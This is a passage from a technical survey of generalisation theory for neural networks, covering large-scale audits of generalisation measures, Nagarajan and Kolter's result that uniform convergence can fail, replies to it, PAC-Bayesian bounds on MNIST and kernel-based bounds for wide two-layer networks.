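The remedy is to vary many settings at once and see which measures still predict the error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and computed about 40 measures for each. They tried three values for each of seven settings, including width, depth, batch size and step size, which gives 2,187 combinations. They aimed to train all the networks to a cross-entropy of 0.01, the same target as in the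 2018 MNIST sweep.

They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$. A pair of networks counts as $+1$ if the measure ranks the two in the same order as their generalisation gaps and $-1$ if it ranks them in the opposite order, and $\tau$ is the average over all pairs. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. The second score averages the correlations obtained by changing one setting at a time.

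| Measure | $\tau$ over all pairs | Share of pairs in the right order | Average over single settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | 37% | −0.341 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 54% | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% | 0.311 |
| Best sharpness measure shown | 0.484 | 74% | 0.516 |

The second score penalises measures that capture only one setting. A measure that identified the depth perfectly but was otherwise random would reach a $\tau$ of 0.362, almost as good as the path norm, but only 0.11 on the second score. Sharpness measures, which did best, quantify how far one can perturb the weights before the training error rises.

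Distance from initialisation predicted generalisation worse than chance, as networks that had moved further usually generalised better. The correlation was negative for every setting except depth, and was −0.833 for dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. Jiang and colleagues suspected that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, might be responsible, but the correlation stayed negative among networks trained without it.

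For changes in width, the correlation was −0.166, almost the same as for the number of weights (−0.171). This suggests that the distance grew with width in these convolutional networks, unlike in the two-layer networks on MNIST. The test used a different architecture and covered only the distance, not the product of norms and inverse margin in the two-layer bound. But it shows that the pattern found by varying the width on MNIST does not hold for networks in general.

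Because averages can hide complete failures, Dziugaite and colleagues looked for the worst case. They tested 24 measures in about 1.6 million comparisons between networks that differed in one setting, each repeated with several random seeds. Every measure predicted the wrong direction in every repetition for at least one change of setting. Changes in width and depth were the hardest to predict. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data correctly, but some based on Frobenius norms rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks such as those of depth 2 and width 8. Nagarajan and Kolter had already reported this problem, which Dziugaite and colleagues were not specifically looking for.

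*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that some failures of this kind are unavoidable for bounds that depend only on the training set and the trained network. Consider a learner that picks, among all the functions that fit the training data, the one with the smallest bound. The correct rule also fits the data, so the bound of the chosen function, and therefore its true error, is at most the bound of the correct rule. The paper calls a setting over-parameterised if no learner does well on all the rules in the class. In such a setting, this learner has a large error for some rules, and the bound of the correct rule must be at least as large. Another learner that outputs that correct rule has zero error, so the bound is far too high for it.

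Their quantitative version uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If the training set is at most half the VC dimension, any estimate of the error is off by about one eighth or more for at least 49% of the combinations of learner and data distribution. For a two-class network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST-sized images, the VC dimension is of order $dh$, roughly 800,000 ignoring constants and logarithms, so a training set of 60,000 images would be well below half of it.

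The theorem allows a bound to be tight for gradient descent on handwritten digits only if the bound uses some fact about the digits or the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues include norm and margin bounds among those the theorem covers, but acknowledge that other researchers read these bounds differently. They also proved that even a bound that uses facts about the algorithm cannot be tight on every distribution if the algorithm learns certain rich classes of rules well.

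In the most recent audit, which concerns small changes in training, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a 50-layer convolutional network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. With SGD and momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 for small training sets and fell as the training set grew. With the same step size but Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, the path norm was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell steadily as the training set grew. Reducing Adam's step size tenfold brought the norm back above 100,000. The test error was nearly the same in all three cases.

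The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image, falling with SGD and rising with Adam. Zhang and Louis attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps enlarging the scores after the predictions have settled.

Zhang and Louis tested a standard PAC-Bayesian measure on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same network and settings. It gave nearly the same values for all three, although the network makes far fewer errors on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. A different kind of PAC-Bayesian bound ranked the data sets correctly and tracked the fall in error as the amount of data grew. This bound uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set, so it doesn't depend on the trained weights.

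That bound has its own weaknesses. Zhang and Louis compute the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates the network as infinitely wide, and for technical reasons they use two-class versions of the data sets. The bound does not depend on the optimiser, so it cannot explain why one way of training does better than another. It also leaves out feature learning in the hidden layers.

Zhang and Louis also discuss the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which solution training finds. They agree that it should when the predictions change, but they criticise measures that change by orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same. They ask researchers who propose a new measure to report how it responds to the step size, the optimiser, the difficulty of the data and continued training after a perfect fit. The MNIST sweep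 over width includes none of these tests.

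## Can uniform convergence explain why these networks generalise?

In its usual form, uniform convergence cannot explain every case of good generalisation. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this with a linear classifier that makes almost no errors on new data, although every uniform convergence bound of this form on its generalisation gap is close to 1. For wide two-layer networks, their evidence is an experiment on synthetic data, and the question is still open for MNIST. Narrower forms of uniform convergence avoid the problem in linear regression, but the proofs do not cover networks with a trained hidden layer.

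### The smallest class that training allows

Researchers had already narrowed the class of functions from everything a network can compute to smaller sets, such as the networks within some distance of their random initialisation. Nagarajan and Kolter narrowed it as far as possible, to the functions that training outputs.

Let $f_S$ be the classifier that training produces from the training set $S$, with the starting weights and the batch order fixed. Let $\hat L_T(f)$ be the fraction of a data set $T$ that $f$ misclassifies. Choose a collection $\mathcal C$ of typical training sets that contains a random training set with probability at least $1-\delta$. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is the smallest value that any such collection allows:

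$$\epsilon_{\text{alg}}=\min_{\mathcal C}\ \sup_{S,T\in\mathcal C}\big|L_0(f_S)-\hat L_T(f_S)\big| .$$

The formula tests the classifier trained on $S$ against every other typical data set $T$, because the bound must hold for the whole class, while generalisation only concerns the case $T=S$. The collection of typical data sets can leave out a share $\delta$ of all data sets, but it has to leave out the same ones for every classifier, so it cannot exclude the data sets on which each classifier does badly.

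### A linear classifier with a bad twin data set

The classifier in this example is trained on $n=1{,}000$ inputs with two equally likely labels, $y=\pm1$. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to $2y/\sqrt n=\pm0.063$, which alone determines the label, and a vector $z$ of $D=1{,}000{,}000$ noise coordinates. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance $32/D$, so the squared length of $z$ is about 32.

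The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase $y f(x)$. Each example therefore adds $y_ix_i$ to the weights. The signal weight becomes $2\sqrt n=63.2$, and the noise weights become $w=\sum_i y_iz_i$. On an input with label $y$, the margin is

$$y f(x)=4+y\,w\cdot z ,$$

since the signal always contributes $63.2\times0.063=4$.

For a new input, $z$ has nothing to do with $w$, and the noise term has mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}\approx1$. The margin is negative only if the noise falls four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about once in 25,000 inputs. For a training input, $w$ contains $y_iz_i$ itself, which adds $\|z_i\|^2\approx32$ to the margin. If we negate the noise part of a training input and keep its signal and label, the same term subtracts 32:

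| Input | Signal | Noise | Typical margin | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 | 0.004% |
| Training | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 | 0% |
| Training, noise negated | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 | 100% |

Let $S'$ be the training set $S$ with all its noise vectors negated. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as likely a training set as $S$. This is enough to make every two-sided bound nearly vacuous. Draw $S$ at random and take any collection $\mathcal C$. The chance that $S$ lies outside $\mathcal C$ is at most $\delta$, and so is the chance that $S'$ lies outside it, because the two have the same distribution. With a further chance of at most $\delta$ each, $f_S$ has a test error above some small $\varepsilon$, or gets part of $S'$ right. If $\delta\le\tfrac14$, these four chances add up to less than 1 (the proof bounds the last one by $2\delta/3$). So some $S$ avoids all four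 problems, and for that $S$

$$\epsilon_{\text{alg}}\ \ge\ \big|L_0(f_S)-\hat L_{S'}(f_S)\big|\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

At $\delta=0.01$, more than 96% of training sets avoid all four problems, so a bound that gives each classifier its own value also fails for nearly all training sets.

The theorem holds when the number of noise dimensions is at least of order $n\ln n$. Its proof uses looser estimates than the calculation above and requires about 15 million noise dimensions for $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$.

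The usual norm-based margin bound on this classifier is $2\|w_{\text{all}}\|\max_i\|x_i\|/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, where $w_{\text{all}}$ holds the signal and noise weights together. At a margin of $\gamma=36$, it is about 1.9. More data does not help, because $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ grows like $\sqrt n$. The theorem also rules out finding a better class by using some other property of the learned weights. A larger margin threshold does not help either. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, for every threshold, the sum of the training margin error and the bound is at least one half in any guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$.

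They proved that the same failure occurs in an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and a frozen hidden layer, where the number of noise dimensions only has to grow like $\ln n$.

### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in an ordinary two-layer ReLU network. The data were points spread evenly over two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. The network had 100,000 hidden units, which gave it about 1,500 weights per training example even with the largest training set. Nagarajan and Kolter trained it with cross-entropy and SGD, using a step size of 0.1 and batches of 64, until 99% of the training points had a margin of at least 10.

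As the training set grew from 4,096 to 65,536 examples, the test error fell like $n^{-0.5}$, a drop of 75%. The bad set consists of every training point, moved straight out or in to the other sphere, with its label flipped. This set has the same distribution as the training set, and the network misclassified every point in it, even when it had about 60,000 points. The rest of the argument is the same as for the linear classifier.

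Both results can hold because of the distances involved. Moving a training point to the other sphere shifts it by only 0.1, while two random points on these spheres are about 1.4 to 1.6 apart. In the plots, the decision boundary bends around the training points, so the nearest point of the other class falls on the wrong side. Around random test points, the boundary mostly lies between the spheres, where it should. New points practically never land in the bends because they are too far from the training points.

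This experiment uses synthetic data and does not prove a theorem about trained networks or show anything about MNIST. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and the bad set perfectly, so the lower bound no longer applies. The network also misclassifies less of the bad set when the training set is too large for the width and input dimension. Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that the boundary may still have small bends at radius 2. On their argument, a practical bound would still be vacuous because it has to hold for many possible distributions, including one whose spheres lie inside those bends.

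Nagarajan and Kolter's argument needs a rule that turns a training set into an equally likely one that the network gets wrong. Both of their rules rely on an exact symmetry of artificial data, and handwritten digits have no obvious symmetry like this. For real networks, they conjecture that a very wide network is roughly a linear model in many random features, and that its weights may split into two parts, as in the linear example. One part would set a simple boundary that determines how nearly all new inputs are classified, and the other would store accidental patterns from the training set that affect the output only near the training points. The norm-based bounds grow with more MNIST data, which is consistent with this conjecture but does not test it directly.

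### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the bound limits the gap between training and test error in both directions, that it applies to the trained classifier itself rather than a simplified copy, and that training uses no explicit regularisation. Most of the replies drop one of the first two assumptions.

Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay. But in their linear example, an ordinary penalty on the squared norm would not help. The penalised solution is a sum of the vectors $y_ix_i$ with nearly equal coefficients, because the training points are so alike. It therefore points in almost the same direction as the unpenalised solution and fails on the same bad set. To help, a penalty would have to shrink the noise weights much more than the signal weight.

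### Errors in the harmless direction

In the proof, the classifier $f_S$ has almost no true error but misclassifies every point in $S'$, so a good classifier looks bad on one data set. To guarantee good performance, we only need to rule out the opposite case, in which a bad classifier looks good on its training set. Bartlett and Long (2020) make this objection in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* and conclude that the 2019 example only shows that uniform convergence cannot prove that a classifier is poor.

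Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, add that Nagarajan and Kolter's approach is meaningless for one-sided bounds. If an algorithm generalises well, we can take $\mathcal C$ to be the training sets that lead to a low test error. Then $L_0(f_S)-\hat L_T(f_S)$ is at most $L_0(f_S)$, which is small. A one-sided bound therefore always exists, but deriving it this way is circular because it assumes the low test error that the bound should predict. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but reply that existing proof techniques all bound both directions.

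A one-sided bound must also hold for a whole class of classifiers, and in the linear example a class defined by the norm is still too large. Reversing the sign of the signal weight while keeping the noise weights fixed gives a classifier with exactly the same norm. Its training margins are about $-4+32=28$, so it gets every training point right, but on new inputs its margin is $-4\pm1$ and it is wrong almost every time. A one-sided bound for all classifiers with that norm and zero training error must therefore be close to 1.

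Taking the size of the margin into account helps only a little. Suppose a bound has the form $G/\gamma^p$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest training margin and $G$ is the same for all classifiers of this norm. The reversed classifier has $\gamma\approx28$ and an error near 1, so $G$ must be at least about $28^p$. For the learned classifier, with $\gamma\approx36$, the bound is therefore at least about $(28/36)^p$, which is 0.78 for $p=1$ and 0.60 for $p=2$.

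*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) proves a general theorem of this kind for linear classification. When the dimension is a large enough multiple of $n$, any such polynomial margin bound is weak for at least nearly half of training sets, even on a classifier with nearly the largest possible margin. In the example, the learned classifier has almost the largest margin that its norm allows and is nearly always right, while a classifier with 78% of that margin is nearly always wrong. A useful guarantee here therefore has to distinguish the largest margin from a merely large one.

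### Counting only the predictors that fit perfectly

Zhou and colleagues restricted the class to predictors with zero training error. They studied linear regression where a few features determine the label, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a very large number of weak junk features carry no information. The exact fit with the smallest norm still has a squared error on new data that approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible value.

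The usual forms of uniform convergence fail in this setting. Over all weight vectors whose norm is at most that of the smallest exact fit, the worst gap between training error and error on new data grows without limit as $n$ increases. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound also fails, and the simplest example is when all the features are junk. A function fitted to the data with every feature negated predicts $-y$ on each original input with label $y$. Its squared error on the original data averages $4\sigma^2$, while its error on new data is $\sigma^2$, so the gap is at least $3\sigma^2$.

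If we include only exact fits whose norm is at most $\alpha$ times the smallest, the worst error on new data approaches

$$\alpha^2\sigma^2 .$$

An exact fit with 10% more norm than necessary has an error at most 21% above the unavoidable noise level. With twice the necessary norm, the error can be four times the noise level. In this setting, a low norm and an exact fit are together enough to keep the error near the noise level, but neither is enough alone. One-sided and two-sided bounds are also equivalent here, because the error on new data cannot be below a training error of zero.

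The class now depends on the training set, which the definition of uniform convergence at the start of this report does not allow. But Zhou and colleagues point out that learning theory has used this version since the 1980s for problems without noise. It is difficult to use here because the constants have to be exact. A proof that the error approaches $\sigma^2$ needs a factor of 1, whereas an earlier bound of the same form had a factor of up to $200{,}000\ln^3 n$, which is about 270 million at $n=60{,}000$.

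Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved the sharp bound for linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, then with high probability every exact fit with norm at most $B$ has a squared error on new data of at most

$$(1+\gamma_n)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

where $\gamma_n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. The trace of $\Sigma$ is the average squared length of an input. Koehler and colleagues also bounded the norm of the smallest exact fit. When many weak directions share the noise, it is at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$, where $w^*$ holds the true weights. Substituting this for $B$ gives an error of about

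$$\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n}\Big)^2 .$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\|w^*\|=1$, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, this bound is 1.21, compared with an unavoidable error of 1. However, the finite-sample version of Koehler and colleagues' main theorem has a constant of up to 66. With that constant and 99% confidence, the theorem applies only above about 20,000 examples, and at 60,000 the finite-sample correction still adds 58% to the bound. They suspect that the result holds well beyond Gaussian inputs, but they prove it only for those.

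The closest result to two-layer networks comes from Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*. Their model uses random features, so training only fits the output layer. They calculated the test error of the smallest exact fit, the classical bound over a slightly larger norm ball, and the bound over only the exact fits in that ball. In the limit of infinite width, these grow or shrink with $n$ as follows:

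| Quantity | With label noise | After 16 times the data | Without noise | After 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical bound | $n^{1/2}$ | 4 times higher | $n^{-1/2}$ | 75% lower |
| Bound over exact fits | constant | unchanged | $n^{-1}$ | 94% lower |
| Test error | constant | unchanged | $n^{-2}$ | 99.6% lower |

With label noise, the classical bound grows because the squared norm needed to fit the noise grows in proportion to $n$. The bound over exact fits stays finite, but its excess over the noise level does not shrink, while the test error's excess shrinks like $1/n$. Without noise, both bounds go to zero, but more slowly than the error.

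As the width (the number of random features) grows, both bounds approach their limits at the same rate as the test error. A uniform convergence bound can therefore track the error well as the width changes but poorly as the amount of data changes. The bound of Neyshabur and colleagues showed the same pattern on MNIST. However, Yang and colleagues' model has no trained hidden layer, so it cannot show whether the two results have the same cause.

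Recent results on learners that minimise the training error are mixed. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives bounds for neural networks that minimise the training error. These are better than bounds that ignore the training algorithm when the number of examples is not much larger than the size of the network. But *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) constructs convex learning problems in which every exact minimiser generalises badly. This can happen with sample sizes proportional to the dimension. These problems don't involve neural networks, but they show that minimising the training error doesn't guarantee good generalisation without some further condition, such as a low norm.

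### What a bound can depend on

Bartlett and Long proved a limit that also covers one-sided bounds, whether or not they are derived using uniform convergence. The result is for linear regression with the minimum-norm exact fit. It applies to any bound that depends only on the fitted function, the number of examples $n$ and the confidence level, holds for a wide range of data distributions, and does not worsen too quickly as $n$ grows. For some harmless-looking Gaussian inputs, the error above the noise level is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, but for most values of $n$ any such bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

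The proof compares two data sources that lead to the same fitted functions. The first draws inputs from a finite list. If we draw $n$ examples from a list of $n$ entries, about 37% of the entries appear exactly once in the training set. The exact fit copies one noisy label for each of these. When such an input comes up again, its label has fresh noise, so the squared difference between the two labels is $2\sigma^2$ on average, twice the error of the best predictor. The fit therefore has an excess error of at least $0.37\sigma^2$, however large $n$ is.

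In the second source, the inputs have a continuous distribution and never repeat, so the copied noise does no harm. Bartlett and Long adjusted the labels of the second source so that its training sets, after averaging the labels of repeated inputs, have the same distribution as those of the first. The fitted functions therefore have the same distribution too. A bound that is valid for the first source must be at least of order $\sigma^2$, so it is far too high for the second.

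Koehler and colleagues explain why Bartlett and Long's result does not contradict their own. Their bound uses the fact that the training error is zero, and it limits the gap between training and test error rather than the excess of test error over the noise level. The bounds that Bartlett and Long consider cannot use the training error or the noise level. Bartlett and Long's result and the later theorem of Gastpar and colleagues both imply that a tight bound needs some information beyond the fitted function, though they differ in what information a bound may use.

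### Replacing the classifier with a simpler one

In the linear example, deleting all the noise weights leaves a classifier with one weight, no errors and a very small uniform convergence bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this does not fully explain why the original classifier works, and their theorem implies that no uniform convergence bound can be extended from the simplified classifier to the original.

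Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, use the simplified classifier for only part of the explanation. Let $f$ be the learned classifier and $Q$ a substitute for it, possibly a random one. The average generalisation gap of $f$ splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[L_0(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big]=\mathbb E\big[L_0(f)-L_0(Q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[L_0(Q)-\hat L_S(Q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\hat L_S(Q)-\hat L_S(f)\big].$$

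Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part. The other two parts compare $f$ with its substitute, one on new data and one on the training data, and need separate arguments. These arguments are easy in the linear example because deleting the noise weights changes the margin on new inputs by only about 1.

Their own example uses strings of $d$ bits, labelled 1 if at most half of the bits are ones. The learner outputs the correct rule, except that it mislabels the mirror image of each training input, in which every bit is flipped. With 1,000 examples and 100 bits, the test error is at most $1{,}000/2^{100}$. But the mirrored training set is as likely as the original, and the classifier mislabels practically all of it, so two-sided uniform convergence fails again.

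The substitute forgets the first $k$ bits of every training input. It draws them again at random and applies the learner to the result. The mistakes that belong to one training input are now spread over $2^k$ possible strings, and no equally likely data set contains many of them. The bound on the average gap of the original classifier is, apart from a negligible term,

$$2\sqrt{\ln2}\;\sqrt{n\,\big((d-k)n+1\big)}\;2^{-k}.$$

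For $n=1{,}000$ and $d=100$, forgetting 10 bits gives a vacuous bound of about 15. Forgetting 20 gives 1.4%, and forgetting 30 gives 0.0013%.

Negrea and colleagues treat linear regression in the same way. Their substitute is the smallest-norm exact fit to the noiseless labels, and they argue that an earlier proof by Bartlett and others used it implicitly. Alexander Tsigler later pointed out an error in this part of the paper, which Negrea and colleagues repaired by adopting the stronger conditions of the earlier proof. Koehler and colleagues object that the substitute hides the role of the low norm and does not predict the error of other exact fits with slightly higher norms.

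The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. The method proves that the original classifier generalises, which is the purpose of a bound. But it needs a suitable substitute for each problem, and nobody has a procedure for constructing one for a network trained on MNIST.

### PAC-Bayes bounds on MNIST

Noise in the weights is one way to obtain a substitute for a real network, and PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to such randomised networks. Let $\hat e$ be the average training error of networks drawn from a distribution $Q$, for example the trained weights plus Gaussian noise, and $e$ their average error on new data. For a prior distribution $P$ chosen before seeing the data, the bound states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

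$$\hat e\ln\frac{\hat e}{e}+(1-\hat e)\ln\frac{1-\hat e}{1-e}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

The left side is zero if $e=\hat e$ and grows as they move apart, so the bound is the largest $e$ that satisfies the inequality. The KL divergence measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$.

Suppose the trained weights are a distance of 10 from their random start and we add noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every weight. If $P$ has the same noise around the random start, the divergence is $10^2/(2\times0.1^2)=5{,}000$. With 60,000 MNIST images, $\delta=0.01$ and an average training error of 3%, the bound is about 15%. To bring it down to 5%, the divergence would have to be below about 280, so at this noise level the weights would have to stay within about 2.4 of their start. More noise also reduces the divergence but raises the training error.

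In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds far below 1 for networks with many more weights than training images. They split the ten digits into two groups and trained a randomised network with 600 hidden units to tell the groups apart. Their bound on its error was about 16%, while its test error was about 3%. However, they adjusted $Q$, the distribution of the network's weights, to make the bound small, so the bound applies to a modified network and not to the one that SGD found.

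The main way to improve the bound is to choose a better prior $P$. If $P$ were equal to $Q$, the divergence would be zero, and an average training error of 1.6% would give a bound of 1.9%, which is about as tight as it can be on MNIST. One can bring the two closer by choosing $P$ with part of the training images and evaluating the bound on the rest. In the extreme case, all the learning happens on the first part, and the bound becomes an ordinary test on held-out images. Such a bound reliably certifies the error, but the more it resembles a held-out test, the less it explains why a wide network generalises.

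The earlier problem returns when we go back from the randomised network to the original one. The left side of the PAC-Bayesian inequality is small only if the two errors are close, whichever is larger. One common method adds terms for how much the loss changes when the noise is removed. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that any bound from this method is at least $e^{-3/2}\approx0.22$ times the tightest algorithm-dependent bound, minus a small correction when the training and test errors are small. In the linear example, the bound is therefore at least about 0.22, while the test error is 0.004%. This proves only that such bounds are loose, although Nagarajan and Kolter call them nearly vacuous.

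Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that noise, compression and similar modifications may work because they suppress the part of the weights that causes uniform convergence to fail. If so, the non-vacuous MNIST bounds apply to the simple part of the network, and a separate argument has to show that the rest does not increase the error on new images. Nagarajan and Kolter also recommend bounds based on stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. In his thesis, Nagarajan turned from uniform convergence bounds to estimating the test error from unlabelled data.

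## Can the course of training predict the test error?

The course of training can predict the test error up to a point for very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. It depends almost entirely on the training images, their labels and the Gram matrix $H$, so one can compute a bound on the test error before training starts. On MNIST this bound rises with the share of random labels, as the test error does, but it passes 1 when only about one label in seven is random. Newer bounds shrink faster with more data and allow ordinary step sizes, but their proofs only cover training that uses every image at every step. When the labels are noisy, theory suggests stopping before the network fits its training set.

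### Why random labels take longer to fit

The convergence theorem of Du and colleagues guarantees the same speed for all labels, yet Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that networks take somewhat longer to fit random labels than true ones. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference for the same network, with fixed output signs and the squared loss $\tfrac12\|u-y\|^2$. The initial hidden weights have a small standard deviation $\kappa$ instead of 1. At $\kappa=0.01$ the initial outputs have a typical size of 0.007, so the initial errors are practically the labels $y$.

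In a wide enough network, $H$ stays close to its infinite-width limit $H^\infty$, and each step multiplies the vector of errors by roughly the same matrix, $I-\eta H^\infty$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $H^\infty$ and $\phi_i$ its eigenvectors, each of length 1. The part of the labels that lies along $\phi_i$ shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\lambda_i$ at every step, so after $k$ steps

$$\|y-u(k)\|=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}(\phi_i\cdot y)^2\Big)^{1/2}\pm\epsilon .$$

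Training fits labels faster when they lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues than when a large share of them lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, with a step size of 0.1, the error falls to 1% of its starting value after 67 steps if the labels are equal and after 136 if they are opposite.

Like Du and colleagues, Arora and colleagues treat the hidden units that could cross their kink as an error term. For a given input, the share of such units is at most of order $n/(\sqrt h\,\kappa\lambda_0)$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue. A smaller $\kappa$ brings the starting outputs closer to zero but leaves more units near their kinks, so the required width grows like $1/\kappa^2$. The full requirement is a width of order $n^7/(\lambda_0^4\kappa^2\delta^4\epsilon^2)$, even more than Du and colleagues needed.

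### From the distance travelled to a bound on the error

The same calculation shows why the weights move a total distance of $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ when the starting outputs are practically zero. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients $\nabla u_i$ at the start, so that $H=Z^\top Z$. Step $k$ changes the weights by about $\eta Z(I-\eta H)^k y$. These changes form a geometric series, which adds up to $ZH^{-1}y$, and the squared length of that vector is

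$$y^\top H^{-1}Z^\top Z H^{-1}y=y^\top H^{-1}y .$$

For the two inputs, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is 3 with equal labels and 6 with opposite labels.

The remaining step is to bound the Rademacher complexity of networks within a distance $B$ of the start. Near the start the network is almost linear in its weights, and each gradient $\nabla u_i$ has squared length $H_{ii}=\tfrac12$. Linear functions of this kind can match $n$ random signs with an average correlation of at most $B\sqrt{n/2}/n=B/\sqrt{2n}$. The generalisation bound doubles the complexity, and the training loss is practically zero after enough steps. With $B=\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$, the test error is therefore at most

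$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top(H^\infty)^{-1}y}{n}}$$

plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(n/(\lambda_0\delta))/n}$. The result holds with probability $1-\delta$ after about $\ln(n/\delta)/(\eta\lambda_0)$ steps. It covers the share of misclassified examples when the labels are $\pm1$, as well as any loss that lies between 0 and 1, has slope at most 1 and is zero for an exact answer.

The width $h$ does not appear in the bound, although the theorem requires $h$ to be very large. Because the output weights stay fixed, the bound also has no counterpart to the initialisation term in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. It can be computed without training the network.

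For two examples the bound is 1.7 or 2.4, which is vacuous. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.1 if $y^\top H^{-1}y=50$.

Arora and colleagues also show for which labelling rules this quantity stays bounded however many examples there are. If $y_i=a(b\cdot x_i)^p$ for a number $a$, a vector $b$ and a power $p$ that is 1 or even, then

$$\sqrt{y^\top(H^\infty)^{-1}y}\le 3p\,|a|\,\|b\|^p .$$

For a linear rule with $a=1$ and $\|b\|=1$, the main term of the bound is at most 0.042 at $n=10{,}000$, and for a fourth power it is at most 0.17. The bound also covers sums of such rules, with their limits added together, and smooth functions whose power series is such a sum, such as a cosine minus 1.

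Odd powers above 1 are missing because a two-layer ReLU network without biases always computes a linear function plus an even one, however it is trained. This follows from $[z]_+=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$. Such a network cannot represent a cubic rule on the whole sphere at any width, though it can still fit the rule's values at finitely many training points.

### The check on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Arora and colleagues tested both results on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from each data set. They scaled every image to length 1 and labelled the classes $+1$ and $-1$. The network had 10,000 hidden units, $\kappa=0.01$ and fixed output weights. They trained it by full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 until the squared loss converged.

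The eigenvalues of $H^\infty$ fell off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Training was faster with the true labels than with random ones, as the formula predicts. Using the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels made training extremely slow.

In a rough calculation, this alignment can change the bound by a factor of 100. A vector $y$ of 10,000 labels of $\pm1$ has squared length 10,000. If $y$ lay entirely along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue 1,000, then $y^\top H^{-1}y$ would be 10 and the bound 0.045. With an eigenvalue of 0.1, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ would be 100,000 and the bound 4.5.

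For the second check, they replaced a growing share of the labels in both the training and test data with random ones. The measure $\sqrt{2y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$ and the test error both rose with the share of random labels. In this respect the measure does better than many of the norms in the MNIST width sweeps, since it separates real labels from random ones using the data alone.

However, the bound is much more sensitive to label noise than an error rate has to be, and its numerical value soon becomes useless. The eigenvalues of $H^\infty$ add up to $n/2$, because every diagonal entry is $\tfrac12$. Random labels have an average squared component of 1 along each eigenvector, so the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is $\sum_i1/\lambda_i$, which is at least $2n$ for any inputs. At $2n$ the bound equals 2. With a share $p$ of random labels, the average is at least $(2p-p^2)\,2n$. At $p=5\%$ the bound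 is then at least 0.62, although only one label in forty is wrong, and from about $p=13.4\%$ it is at least 1 and therefore vacuous.

### Replacing one training example

All the bounds so far limit the size of a class of functions. Stability bounds, which Nagarajan and Kolter recommended, start from the training algorithm instead. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with example $z_i$ replaced by a fresh one. The average generalisation gap is exactly

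$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_{S^{(i)}},z_i)-\ell(f_S,z_i)\big],$$

where $\ell(f,z)$ is the loss of $f$ on $z$. The network trained on $S^{(i)}$ has never seen $z_i$, so its loss on $z_i$ is an honest test loss, while $f_S$ has trained on it.

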